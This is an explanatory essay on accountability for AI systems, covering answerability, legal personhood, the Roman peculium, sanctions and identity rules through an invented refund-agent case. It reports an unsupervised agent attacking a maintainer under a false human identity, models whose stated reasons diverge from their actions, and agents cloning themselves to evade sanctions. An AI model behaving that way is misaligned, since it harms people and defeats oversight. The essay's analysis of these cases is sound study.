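# Accountability for AI systems: who answers for a machine's actions, and by what means

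## What it means to hold an AI system to account

Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one must explain and justify its conduct to the other, and may face consequences if the explanation falls short. A minister is accountable to parliament in this way, a surgeon to a disciplinary tribunal, and a shop assistant to a manager. The question now arises for artificial intelligence because organisations use software for work that people used to do and answer for, such as deciding who gets a loan or whether a customer gets a refund. Some of this software consists of AI agents, which take actions over several steps, such as making a payment or running code, with little human direction. Someone whom an agent has treated wrongly will want at least a reason, as she would from an official, but it is often unclear who must give her one.

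*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys how several disciplines use the word "accountability" and cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Much of the recent writing on AI nonetheless starts from one definition, from the study of public administration.

### Bovens's definition and the five questions

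Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is about the European Union, which critics accused of "accountability deficits". He wanted a definition narrow enough to let a researcher check whether a given official or agency was subject to accountability at all. His definition has two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor must explain what it did and justify it, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and consequences may follow for the actor. Either party can be a person or an organisation. A forum might be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be whoever gave the actor the job, since courts and professional bodies judge people they never hired.

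Each part of the definition rules something out. A press release is not accountability because it addresses nobody in particular. Neither is a company's voluntary explanation, because the company has no obligation to give it, nor an annual report that readers cannot question. The clause about consequences is disputed, since some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens disagrees, but he requires only that a consequence be possible, whether or not one follows in a given case. He also avoids the word "sanction" in the definition, because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without being able to punish anybody. A fine counts as a consequence, and so does having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

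To apply this to a case it helps to have it as questions. Bovens himself asks to whom the account goes, who gives it, what conduct it covers and why the actor feels compelled to give it. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, work with seven features, which include the standard for judging the conduct and what follows from the judgement. Evidence has no line of its own in either list. With software it needs one, because, as Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, argues, nobody can answer for a computer system without records of how it ran and how people built it. That leaves five questions:

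1. Who answers?
2. To whom?
3. For what, and by which standard?
4. On what evidence?
5. With what consequence?

In an invented example, a retailer uses a refund agent that it bought from a software firm, which built the agent on a model that another company trained. The retailer is usually called the deployer, the software firm the provider, and the model company the developer. The agent decides 10,000 refund requests a month, averaging €120 each, for a total of €1.2 million. It may pay out up to €1,000 on a request without anyone's approval.

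### From handing over the task to correcting the system

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, turns the relation Bovens describes into a process with seven stages. Someone delegates a task to an AI agent, a forum requests an explanation, a response comes back, the two sides debate it, the forum reaches a judgment, it imposes a sanction, and somebody updates the system. In the refund example, the retailer deploys the agent, a customer who was refused asks why, the retailer replies, the customer disputes the reply, a complaints manager or an ombudsman decides, the retailer faces a penalty, and an engineer corrects the agent.

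Kun draws this as a Markov chain, a diagram of states joined by arrows that each have a probability. Some arrows run backwards, since a forum that finds the answer incomplete can reopen the debate or ask for more. Others skip ahead, because an awkward question can prompt a fix without any judgment. Kun puts no numbers on the arrows, but the diagram helps show why many complaints never lead to a correction. Suppose the process has an 80% chance of continuing at each of the six steps from delegation to correction, with no loops or shortcuts. The chance of completing all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. If only one wronged customer in ten complains in the first place, that chance falls to about 3%.

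Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, because the system's operator has more power than the forum. The operator holds the information, and the forum often needs the operator's cooperation to get it. Understanding what the system did does not remove this imbalance. The prospect of a sanction gives the operator a reason to appear, answer properly, accept the verdict and change something. Kun's historical example is Magna Carta, under which any four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress. The king had reason to listen because the twenty-five could enforce the charter by arms. Kun sees punishment only as a means to better conduct later, so he makes correcting the system a separate stage.

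Taken literally, Kun's requirement seems too strong. Novelli and colleagues point to arrangements with no enforcement, such as those between states with no central government above them, and treat these as surrogates for full accountability rather than as its absence. Kun's own success story also doesn't quite fit a strict reading. Researchers audited pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants, with the company's cooperation. The "sanction" was publication of the findings, after the company had been promised 30 days to repair any faults, and there was no debate stage. If publicity is enough, Kun's requirement comes close to Bovens's, that the operator must be unable to rule out a consequence. This version is more defensible, and it would still exclude a complaints page on which every exchange ends in only an apology.

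Kun's example of failed accountability is the Houston school district, which used a proprietary algorithm to score teachers and relied on the scores in decisions about dismissal and pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software calculated a score, so accountability failed at the response stage, and it took a court case to restore it. The district stopped using the algorithm about a decade after introducing it.

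### Near-synonyms

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies bearing on accountability in applications of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They found that researchers treat accountability as interchangeable with transparency, explainability or liability and, of the review's five dimensions of accountability, study enforcement and redress least. The two findings may be connected, because researchers who equate accountability with disclosure will study disclosure rather than enforcement and redress.

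Transparency means making information available. If the retailer posts the agent's refusal rate on its website every month, anyone can read the figure, but nobody at the retailer has to answer questions about it. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this "publication without consequence". Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Jonathan Fox, who distinguishes soft from hard accountability. In his account, the capacity to demand an explanation is enough to produce the soft form, while the hard form also requires the capacity to sanction or compensate.

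Explainability concerns whether people can find out why a system did what it did. Kroll's account of the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows that a failure can be explained almost completely without any particular person answering for it. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine crashed while converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format. The backup was running the same computation, so it could not take over. The guidance software then treated bad data as a real deviation and swung the nozzles to their limit, and the rocket broke apart, with direct losses of about $370 million. Investigators could explain nearly all of this, yet no individual and no part of the development team bore direct responsibility. Kroll notes, however, that the European Space Agency as a whole did answer for the failure, and that engineering practice changed. Whether the lack of accountability among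 individuals and teams was a defect depends on which level one thinks should answer.

Responsibility has more senses than the other words, among them having a duty, having caused something and deserving blame. The public administration scholar Melvin Dubnick, quoted by Cranefield and Oren, imagines someone who leaves a seat empty on a bus, so that two strangers end up next to each other and later marry. The person who left the seat is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will ever call on them to account for it. People can also be called to account for things they didn't cause, as when a minister answers to parliament for a mistake by a civil servant she has never met. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the distinction philosophers tend to make between responsibility as answerability, an obligation to give one's reasons, and responsibility as blameworthiness.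 The demand for an answer comes first, and the person is to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. This order is useful when a machine has acted, because a forum can require an answer before anyone has settled who is to blame, or whether anyone is. Philosophers call the cases where nobody seems to be to blame "responsibility gaps".

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist without blame. Suppose the refused customer threatens to sue, and the retailer pays her €120 to drop the matter. The retailer gives no reasons for the refusal and does not change the agent, so she receives compensation but no account of what happened.

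Accountability also needs to be distinguished from other forms of control, since so much AI safety work consists of them. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, and the others, such as orders, budgets and rules, can work without anybody justifying anything. The €1,000 ceiling on the refund agent, for example, limits what can go wrong without any explanation, although the manager who chose it can be asked to justify the amount.

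### Three meanings of "accountable AI"

People who call for accountable AI may be asking for quite different things.

Most often they mean that people should answer for the machine. Kroll argues that those who create, operate and control a computer system can and must answer for its outcomes. In this sense, the retailer answers for the refund agent as part of its own conduct, much as it does for its price list.

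Others want the machine to supply material for the account. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose stated reasons auditors can examine, without claiming that it is a moral agent. They trained versions of three openly available models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating, using the original rules for some versions and self-serving inversions for others. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a secret that a user was keeping from a partner. Training on the inverted rules shifted the models' justifications from safety towards self-interest, so the stated reasons reflected the training data. This is useful to an auditor, but it does not make the reasons true, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the action a model selected systematically diverged from the rationale it gave. They reply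 that a forum judging a person also has to assess the explanation offered, without access to the person's thoughts. This reply is only partly convincing, because although a forum can check either explanation against other evidence, it can punish a person for lying but not a model.

In the third meaning, the literal one, the machine itself answers. Cranefield and Oren want software agents that can give accounts, demand them from one another and learn from the exchange. In their fictional earthquake scenario, a supply robot arrives hours late after hitting an unmapped obstacle. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allowed one only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator cuts the threshold to one hour. She also postpones maintenance on the mapping drones so they can fly more often, and several fail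 a few days later. The robots explain their actions and accept corrections, but the supervisor who investigates the failures faults the operator for not consulting a technician.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that law will need to be able to hold AI agents themselves accountable, in addition to their principals or instead of them. It compares a legal system that cannot do this to one in which Wal-Mart could be liable for a murderous employee but the employee could not. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) disagree, arguing that an AI system lacks the capacities needed to be held accountable, since nobody can sue it, imprison it or make it feel remorse.

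The five questions show where these views differ. If people answer for the machine, the answer to "who answers?" is a person or a company. If the machine only supplies material, it is part of the answer to "on what evidence?", along with the logs and test results. The machine itself is the answer to "who answers?" only on the literal reading, which makes the fifth question very hard.

### Accounts owed before anything goes wrong

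Accountability in Bovens's sense looks back at conduct. With an AI system, much of the conduct worth asking about happens before the harm, while people are deciding what risks to run. Organisations usually arrange those decisions as a cycle. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), an international standard, runs from identifying risks through analysing, evaluating and treating them to monitoring, review and reporting. Each stage contains a choice that somebody may later have to defend:

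| Stage | The choice at the retailer | The account |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Which failures to look for, such as refusing valid claims or paying fraudsters | The project team explains to the risk owner what it looked for and what it left out |
| Assess | How often each failure will happen, and what it will cost | The team justifies its estimates to the risk owner |
| Treat | Whether to drop the agent, insure against losses or limit it, and at what sum | The manager who set the €1,000 ceiling gives her reasons to the board |
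| Monitor | Which decisions to check, and how often | The operations team reports errors to the risk owner and the board |
| Accept | Whether the remaining risk is tolerable | The risk owner answers to the board, and perhaps later to a regulator or a court |

The risk owner in this table is the named person who decides whether a risk is acceptable and answers for that decision. She accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards. This is the stage where it is easiest to leave the responsible person unnamed. For AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, which probably would not include a refund agent, *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires measures such that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". That clause does not specify who makes the judgement. The British government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*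 is more definite for public bodies. The board determines how much risk the organisation is willing to take, and the organisation must either disclose that it complies with the main principles or explain publicly why it has departed from them. In workshops that Hohma, Boch and colleagues (2023) ran for *Investigating accountability for Artificial Intelligence through risk governance*, AI practitioners from universities and industry called for clearer definitions of risk and of who is accountable for what, among other things.

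Suppose the retailer's risk owner accepts that the agent will wrongly refuse 1% of requests. At 10,000 requests a month, 100 customers would be wrongly denied a total of €12,000, based on the average claim. Those customers bear the risk she accepted, though nobody consulted them.

### One wrongly refused customer

One of the hundred customers bought a coffee machine for €120, and it stopped working after six weeks. The agent refused her a refund because the retailer's 30-day returns period had passed, but that period is for customers who change their minds, and different rules cover faulty goods. Suppose she lives in Britain and is covered by its law. The consumer regulator there, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has published guidance that uses a refund agent as one of its examples.

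The retailer answers to the customer. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. The law firm Knights, in *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI*, adds that UK law does not regard the agent as a party to the contract, so a claim for breach has to go against the business. The retailer may have its own complaint against the software firm, and the software firm against the model company, but the customer does not have to pursue either of them. Inside the retailer, the risk owner answers for letting the agent run with this fault, or for not knowing about it.

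The company answers first to the customer and then possibly to a court or the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), while the risk owner answers to the board. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which several forums examine the same conduct but want different information and apply different tests.

The customer's complaint concerns one refusal, judged against her statutory right over faulty goods and the retailer's own terms. A regulator would also ask about the retailer's procedures. The CMA expects a business to test its agent before deployment and to have someone with suitable experience regularly review its exchanges with customers. The reviewer should check, among other things, that decisions reflect the nature of the request and any difference in time limits. A check much like this would have caught the error. The retailer could therefore satisfy the regulator about its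 procedures and still owe the customer €120, and paying her promptly would not show that those procedures were adequate.

The evidence would be her message, the order record and the log, which is the automatic record of what the agent received and did. The retailer would also need the version of the instructions the agent was working from that day, because someone may have edited them since. It could ask the agent why it refused and would get a fluent reply, but given the results in *Follow the Norm*, that reply is better treated as a lead to check against the log.

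The consequence should be that the retailer pays her the money she is owed, corrects the agent, and checks its past refusals for the same mistake, because most of the people affected may never have complained. The CMA can also fine the retailer up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and possibly order it to compensate consumers. Without sanctions of this kind, the retailer could profit from the fault. If ten of the hundred customers complain and the retailer refunds only those ten, it pays out €1,200 a month and keeps the €10,800 it owes the other ninety.

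## Whether the machine itself can be the one that answers

In the refund case the retailer answers to the customer, and the agent only supplies evidence. Some lawyers and philosophers think an AI system could take the retailer's place, or answer alongside it. They usually propose giving the system legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which would let it own property and be sued. The idea drew wide attention in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The request had no legal force. In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics and law signed an open letter against it, and in 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personhood.

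A legislature could make a machine a legal person, as companies already are. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of New Zealand's Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 without any claim that it was conscious. It is harder to say whether people harmed by a machine would be better off if it were a legal person.

### The case against

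Suppose the refund agent were a legal person and the customer with the broken coffee machine sued it for her €120. She could win and still collect nothing, because the agent owns nothing. Someone could open a bank account for it, but the account might be empty by the time she tried to collect. A court has other ways to deal with a human wrongdoer, from a forced apology to prison, but most of them would have little effect on software. An order to stop doing something depends on the court's power to punish contempt, and Lemley and Casey warn in *Remedies for Robots* (2019) that such orders will often be hard to apply to a robot. The agent may also not care what the court does to it.

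The effect on the retailer is more worrying. Once the agent is a separate legal person with its own debts, the retailer can argue that the customer can claim only against the agent. Creditors of the International Tin Council faced a similar problem. A group of states had set up the Council as a separate legal person, and it ran up large debts trying to support the price of tin before becoming insolvent in 1985. When the creditors pursued the member states, the House of Lords held that their contracts were with the Council alone. Courts can sometimes "pierce the veil" and hold the people who control a legal person responsible, but they rarely do so, and an autonomous system may have nobody giving it instructions. Firms would therefore have a motive to give their riskiest work to machines with little money.

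Nguyen and colleagues go further in *No One to Blame*, holding that no engineering or regulation can remove the obstacles to holding an AI system accountable. Of their three examples, lawsuits and prison support this less well than remorse does. A statute could make an AI system a defendant, and an operator can confine or switch off software more easily than a state can imprison a person. A legislature can't make an AI system feel remorse, but companies are held accountable without feeling it.

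### Companies, ships and ownerless agents

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems with companies. He uses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 with the loss of almost two hundred lives, to show the problem with holding only individuals responsible. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but no individual bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the disaster, and the law did not treat the company itself as a responsible agent. List would hold the company responsible and direct sanctions at its assets or its permission to operate. He thinks it may make sense to treat a highly autonomous AI system in the same way, because it could do harm even if its developer, owner and operator had all taken proper care. People do not normally blame parents for what their adult children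 do, and he thinks the designer of such a system may be in a similar position.

List's conditions for responsibility are that an entity can judge its options as right or wrong and act on that judgement, has the information to do so, and controls what it does. The convenience of having a culprit is not enough to make something responsible, and neither is causing harm, as a hurricane does. The conditions do not include having feelings, and a well-organised company can meet them through compliance departments and ethics committees. List wrote that the AI systems of the time did not meet them. Language models now produce moral judgements fluently, but the first condition also requires acting on those judgements. *Follow the Norm* found that models' stated rationales diverged from their chosen actions, which counts against their meeting that condition.

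He would have regulators allow an autonomous system in high-stakes settings only if it met these conditions or its legal representatives took over full responsibility for it, possibly backed by assets or insurance. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding when there are other ways to check a system's quality, and that the transfer to representatives relies on ordinary rules about the responsibility of groups. This seems right about how the licence would work in practice, since few firms would try to build a moral machine if their representatives could simply accept responsibility instead.

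The comparison with companies also has a weak point. When a fine on a company works, it does so because shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs, and those people can change what the company does. List himself notes that people make up a company, whereas they typically only design and run an AI system. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, quote several writers who rely on the comparison, including Gabriel Hallevy, who says that since criminal law already covers companies, it would be unreasonable to exempt AI systems, which imitate human attributes much better. But how closely a company resembles a human being has little to do with why a fine works.

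Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, and they avoid asking whether a machine deserves it. An AI system might then be open to sanctions and able to make contracts without having a vote or any claim to consciousness. Their precedent is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue the ship itself because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If no owner turns up to settle the claim, a court can order the sale of the ship or its cargo.

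Their hard case is an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running after its owner dies. They reject the simple remedy of requiring every agent to have a responsible owner or guardian, because owners die or hide. Hiding is already a problem. Nguyen and colleagues discuss an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, that published an attack on a software project's maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator.

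Personhood may not help here. A hidden operator can leave an agent unregistered as easily as he can leave it without a named owner. Either scheme relies on banks, hosting companies and model providers to refuse service to agents without the required documents, and they could demand an owner's name as readily as a certificate of personhood. The case for personhood is stronger when an agent's owner has died, since there is no one left to name. Even then, a legislature could let courts seize the agent's money and shut down its server without making it a person.

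### The Roman peculium and its digital version

If a machine had a fund behind it, a claimant who sued it could be paid. The model for this comes from ancient Rome, as Heine and Quintavalla (2023) explain in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*. After the second century BC, the heads of Roman households delegated more and more of their business to slaves. A slave had no legal personality, so an unpaid supplier could not sue him. The supplier could not sue the master either, because under the older civil law a contract bound only those who had made it. Since the master kept the profits of the business but owed none of its debts, traders grew reluctant to deal with other people's slaves.

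The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, responded by gradually creating legal actions against the master. One of these relied on the *peculium*, a fund that the master legally owned but the slave managed. The slave could trade with it without asking permission for each deal. If he left a debt unpaid, the creditor could sue the master for up to the value of the fund.

The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has considered a digital peculium for AI, and Leibo and colleagues describe it as registered capital or insurance to cover the damage an agent may do. For the refund agent it might work as follows:

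1. The retailer pays €20,000 into an escrow account, which a third party holds, and registers the account under the agent's name.
2. The agent decides refunds without approval for each one.
3. A customer who proves that the agent wrongly refused her draws her €120 from the account.
4. When the account is empty, the agent stops working until the retailer refills it.
5. Nobody can claim more from the retailer than the account contained.

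The cap on claims makes this a peculium rather than an ordinary deposit, and customers may lose money because of it. If wrongful refusals came to €12,000 a month and two months of claims arrived together, the claims would total €24,000, and customers would lose the €4,000 above the cap.

Roman creditors had other remedies besides the fund:

| Remedy | When a creditor could use it | What the master owed |
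|---|---|---|
| *Actio exercitoria* | The master had put the slave in charge of a ship | The whole debt, within the scope of the appointment |
| *Actio institoria* | The master had appointed the slave to manage a shop or other business | The whole debt, within the scope of the appointment |
| *Actio quod iussu* | The master had ordered the particular deal, or approved it afterwards | The whole debt |
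| *Actio de peculio* | The slave had traded on the strength of the fund | Up to the value of the fund |
| *Actio de in rem verso* | The deal had benefited the master | Up to the benefit |
| *Actio tributoria* | The master knew the slave was trading with the fund's assets | A share of those assets, with the master's own claims on an equal footing |

The retailer has appointed its agent to a defined job, which looks more like managing a shop than trading on a separate fund. By Roman standards it would probably owe the whole €24,000. The *actio de in rem verso* also supports this, because a wrongful refusal leaves the customer's money with the retailer. Normally a master could deduct what the slave owed him before paying anyone else, but the *actio tributoria* put his claim on an equal footing with the others. If the retailer charged the fund €6,000 for running the agent and deducted it first,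 the customers would share the remaining €14,000. Under the *actio tributoria*, they would hold €24,000 of the €30,000 in claims and receive €16,000.

The peculium is therefore a poor precedent for capping the liability of a company that uses an agent in its own business. Heine and Quintavalla think a cap is sensible for more entrepreneurial agents, which may make contracts that nobody foresaw, because rules that only suppress such activity would forgo its economic benefits. They also stress that slaves were people, with human abilities, and that Roman law is not a blueprint. The fund covered contracts, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot never agreed to deal with an agent whose fund holds €20,000, so they would also allow for liability insurance. The scheme doesn't require the agent to be a legal person, since the slave wasn't one and the fund belonged to the master.

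### What a sanction can do to software

Whether it makes sense to sanction an AI system depends on what the sanction is for. The available measures are to retrain the system, restrict it, withdraw it or take its money.

Deterrence requires something that can foresee a loss and act to avoid it, which does not obviously require feelings. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that an AI system without property has nothing to lose, but that sanctions could deter one with property rights, as they deter companies. That could be true of a system that plans far ahead and needs money or computing power for its goals. The refund agent isn't such a system, and would probably decide a request the same way whether its fund held €20,000 or €2. The software firm could train it to protect the balance, but it might then discourage complaints instead of deciding correctly.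 Punishing one agent also wouldn't automatically affect the others. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote, observe that companies take the punishment of other companies very seriously, but other AI agents would change only if they had information about the punishment and their designers had made them respond to it.

Retraining or withdrawing the agent does not repay the customer who lost €120. The agent's fund could repay her, but the retailer supplied that money, and she could recover it by suing the retailer. The fund makes a difference mainly when the agent's owner is missing or insolvent.

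Incapacitation, making further harm impossible, often works better on software than on people. The retailer can require a person's approval before the agent refuses any request, or it can switch the agent off. But others may depend on the system. Leibo and colleagues note that an agent that directs financial transactions or regulates an important supply chain may become like a bank that is too big to fail. Withdrawing it would then hurt people who had done nothing wrong.

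Software is easier to reform than a person. An engineer can edit the agent's instructions on faulty goods and rerun last year's requests to see whether the fault has gone, whereas prison may or may not change someone. But fining the agent will not correct it. The retailer can change the agent's instructions, the software firm can rebuild it, and often only the model company can retrain the underlying model, so a court that wants reform has to order one of them to act. The same is true of restricting or withdrawing the agent, so an apparent sanction on the machine is usually an order to a company.

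### Someone to punish

Victims may also want to see somebody punished, and Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that robots will frustrate this wish. When something causes harm, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it, and robots will cause a growing share of the harm. But a robot probably lacks the mental capacities that make punishment deserved, and its makers may have neither intended the harm nor shown the recklessness or gross negligence that would justify punishing them. This leaves a "retribution gap", in which people want to blame someone but there is no suitable target. Danaher distinguishes this gap from the question of who pays, because strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, or a social insurance fund can compensate victims without identifying anyone who deserves punishment.

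His evidence for the first step is psychological. People will punish those who break group norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and experiments by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley suggest that people fit the punishment to the offender's blame. After the financial crisis of 2008, fining banks did not satisfy the public, and many people wanted individual bankers to be punished.

A strict believer in retribution could answer that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this as a point about what people deserve, but he is concerned with what happens when the wish to punish goes unmet. People may scapegoat a programmer who did little wrong, or lose trust in the courts and carry out punishment themselves. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and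 slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

One way to close the gap would be to make senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work, but he recalls the case of the Japanese commander Tomoyuki Yamashita. The United States executed Yamashita for war crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. For ordinary commercial systems, the gap is probably smaller than Danaher suggests. A risk owner who has knowingly accepted that 100 customers a month will lose out cannot say that nobody expected it, even if her decision would not justify criminal punishment.

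In *Revenge against Robots*, Mulligan (2018) is open to punishing a robot for the sake of the people it hurt. In her example, a gardening robot that learns from experience starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes, while other robots of the same kind behave normally. Its makers could not reasonably have foreseen this, so she thinks the robot is best seen as the cause of the damage. Punishing it would be justified if this restored the victim's sense of standing, whatever the robot deserved. Research she cites suggests this would be difficult. One study found revenge satisfying when the offender recognised why he was suffering, and another found that punishing someone can keep people thinking about the offence. A robot may be unable to show such recognition, so Mulligan wants an authority or the public to formally acknowledge the wrong.

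If public acknowledgement is what matters, though, a finding against the retailer or an apology from it could provide that without punishing a machine. Mulligan also recognises that the punishment may fall on an innocent owner, and she compares it to the much-criticised practice of seizing an owner's property because someone else used it in a crime. Danaher warns that manufacturers may design machines to attract blame. He cites an experiment in which people held robots more responsible the more human the robots looked, so a firm might gain by giving its refund agent a name and a face.

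### Copies and new names

A sanction on a machine also has to be hard to escape. Human systems of accountability depend on the fact that people cannot easily change their bodies or their social relationships. Leibo and colleagues point out that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of a failed business may start a "phoenix company" to avoid its liabilities. A human operator could also copy the agent. If a regulator ordered the refund agent off the market, the software firm could load the same model and instructions under a new name the same day.

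It is not obvious what the regulator should have banned. Banning the name would be useless. Banning the underlying model would take it away from every other business that uses it, most of which have done nothing wrong. Leibo and colleagues identify the agent with its interaction history, data, tools and connecting code. But an engineer can change any of those slightly, and someone would have to decide how much change makes a new agent.

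Identity rules would therefore have to make a new identity expensive. Leibo and colleagues sketch two designs. In the "individualist" one, a registrar issues each agent a permanent identifier after checking its code and the identity of its operator, if it has one. The operator may have to lodge a deposit, which it loses after a violation, and model providers check a register of sanctions before they run the agent. The deposit must exceed what someone can earn under a new identity before being detected. For example, losing €20,000 will not deter someone who can make €50,000 in that time.

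In the "relational" design, an agent can operate only as part of a network, for instance under a supervisor that has agreed to monitor it. If the agent causes harm, the supervisor may lose some of its own powers, and later agents from the same source may face closer checks. A clone of the agent gains little, because it lacks the relationships it needs to operate. But the supervisors may also be software, and unless the chain of supervision ends with a person or a company, the sanction only passes from one program to another.

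Both designs rely on gatekeepers. An operator who runs an openly available model on their own machines can avoid the model provider, but perhaps not the banks and businesses the agent deals with. Identifiers would still help those businesses control what agents may do, whether or not anyone regards the agents as persons.

### Legal duties without personhood

A different approach is to build agents that obey the law. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to carry out illegal orders. An agent completely loyal to its user would be dangerous, because an official who wanted to break the law would no longer need human subordinates willing to help. O'Keefe and colleagues think statutes no longer need to be translated into computer code, as earlier scholars imagined, because language models can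 read and reason about the original text. The agents would have legal duties, drawn from areas such as constitutional and criminal law, without the rights of a legal person.

The proposal's advantage is that the agent's obedience to the law would not depend on whether it had anything to lose. A refund agent that applied the law on faulty goods could have caught the mistake over the coffee machine, regardless of the retailer's returns policy. It could still make mistakes, because laws are often vague and it may lack facts it needs, such as whether the customer dropped the machine. An agent that refused every doubtful instruction would be of little use. In Bovens's terms, the proposal is a form of control rather than accountability. If the agent breaks the law anyway, someone still has to explain why it was in service.

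### The law in 2026

Courts are unlikely to declare an AI system a legal person unless a statute requires it, and the EU has generally resisted the idea in its rules. Under British law, the business answers for the machine instead, as in the coffee machine case.

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces how two American states ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho's 2022 law provides that AI, along with animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, "shall not be granted personhood". Its sponsor had warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels with robot staff. Utah's 2024 law forbids government entities to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI and a long list of other things. Legislators elsewhere have introduced similar bills. North Dakota's 2023 bill would also have denied personhood to corporations, but the legislature removed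 the ban and passed only a general definition of "person".

The statutes seem to have been concerned mainly with what counts as a person, rather than with liability for harm. Liebman reads them as a reaction to campaigns to extend personhood to animals, nature and AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, found that the states use genetics to decide who counts as a person, an idea that goes back to laws declaring embryos to be persons.

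It is unclear whether the bans on AI personhood would let a state give AI agents duties of their own, as O'Keefe and colleagues want. On what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person, so giving AI agents duties would make them persons, which might conflict with Idaho's ban. On the rival "bundle" theory, personhood arises from a cluster of rights and duties, and a single duty would probably not be enough. The Idaho and Utah laws also leave corporate personhood in place. Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal status of companies that operate through AI. Someone who wanted an AI system to control property and make contracts there could try registering a company and letting the system run it, and a wronged customer would then sue the company.

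## Deciding which people and organisations answer

A company or public body that answers for an AI system has often built only a small part of it. New York City's MyCity chatbot, set up to advise people on running a business, told users they could take a cut of their workers' tips and fire an employee for reporting sexual harassment. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, points out that nobody at City Hall had written code telling it to give this advice. The city had still released the chatbot to the public. Whether the city, the suppliers of the technology, or all of them should answer depends partly on what each could have known and done.

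### From the model company to the customer

In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) look for duties among those who commission, design, build, oversee and operate a system. For the refund agent, this means considering the integrator as well as the developer, provider and deployer. The integrator is a contractor that connects the agent to the retailer's order records and payment system. The other parties are the user, who enters a request, and the affected person, who is subject to the decision.

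| Party | In the example | What it controls | What it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model company | Training, updates and the terms of use | How the model does on general tests, but not what the retailer sells |
| Provider | The software firm | The agent's default instructions, its tools and the tests before sale | Faults that other clients have reported |
| Integrator | The contractor | Which records the agent can read and which payments it can make | Which information the agent lacks |
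| Deployer | The retailer | Whether to use the agent, the returns policy, the €1,000 ceiling and the amount of checking | Complaints, and error rates if it measures them |
| User | The customer, or an employee who enters the request for her | The description of the problem | What went in and what came back |
| Affected person | The customer | Little except whether to complain | That the coffee machine broke after six weeks |

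The model company can change the model for everybody, but it has never seen the returns policy. The customer has almost no control, although she knows the fact that decides her case.

Some systems make this imbalance worse. *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) describes Robodebt, a system the Australian government introduced in 2016 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It compared people's benefit records with their annual tax assessments and often miscalculated. Recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, although they knew the least about the calculation. A federal court ruled the system unlawful in 2019.

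### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, reconsiders them for machine learning.

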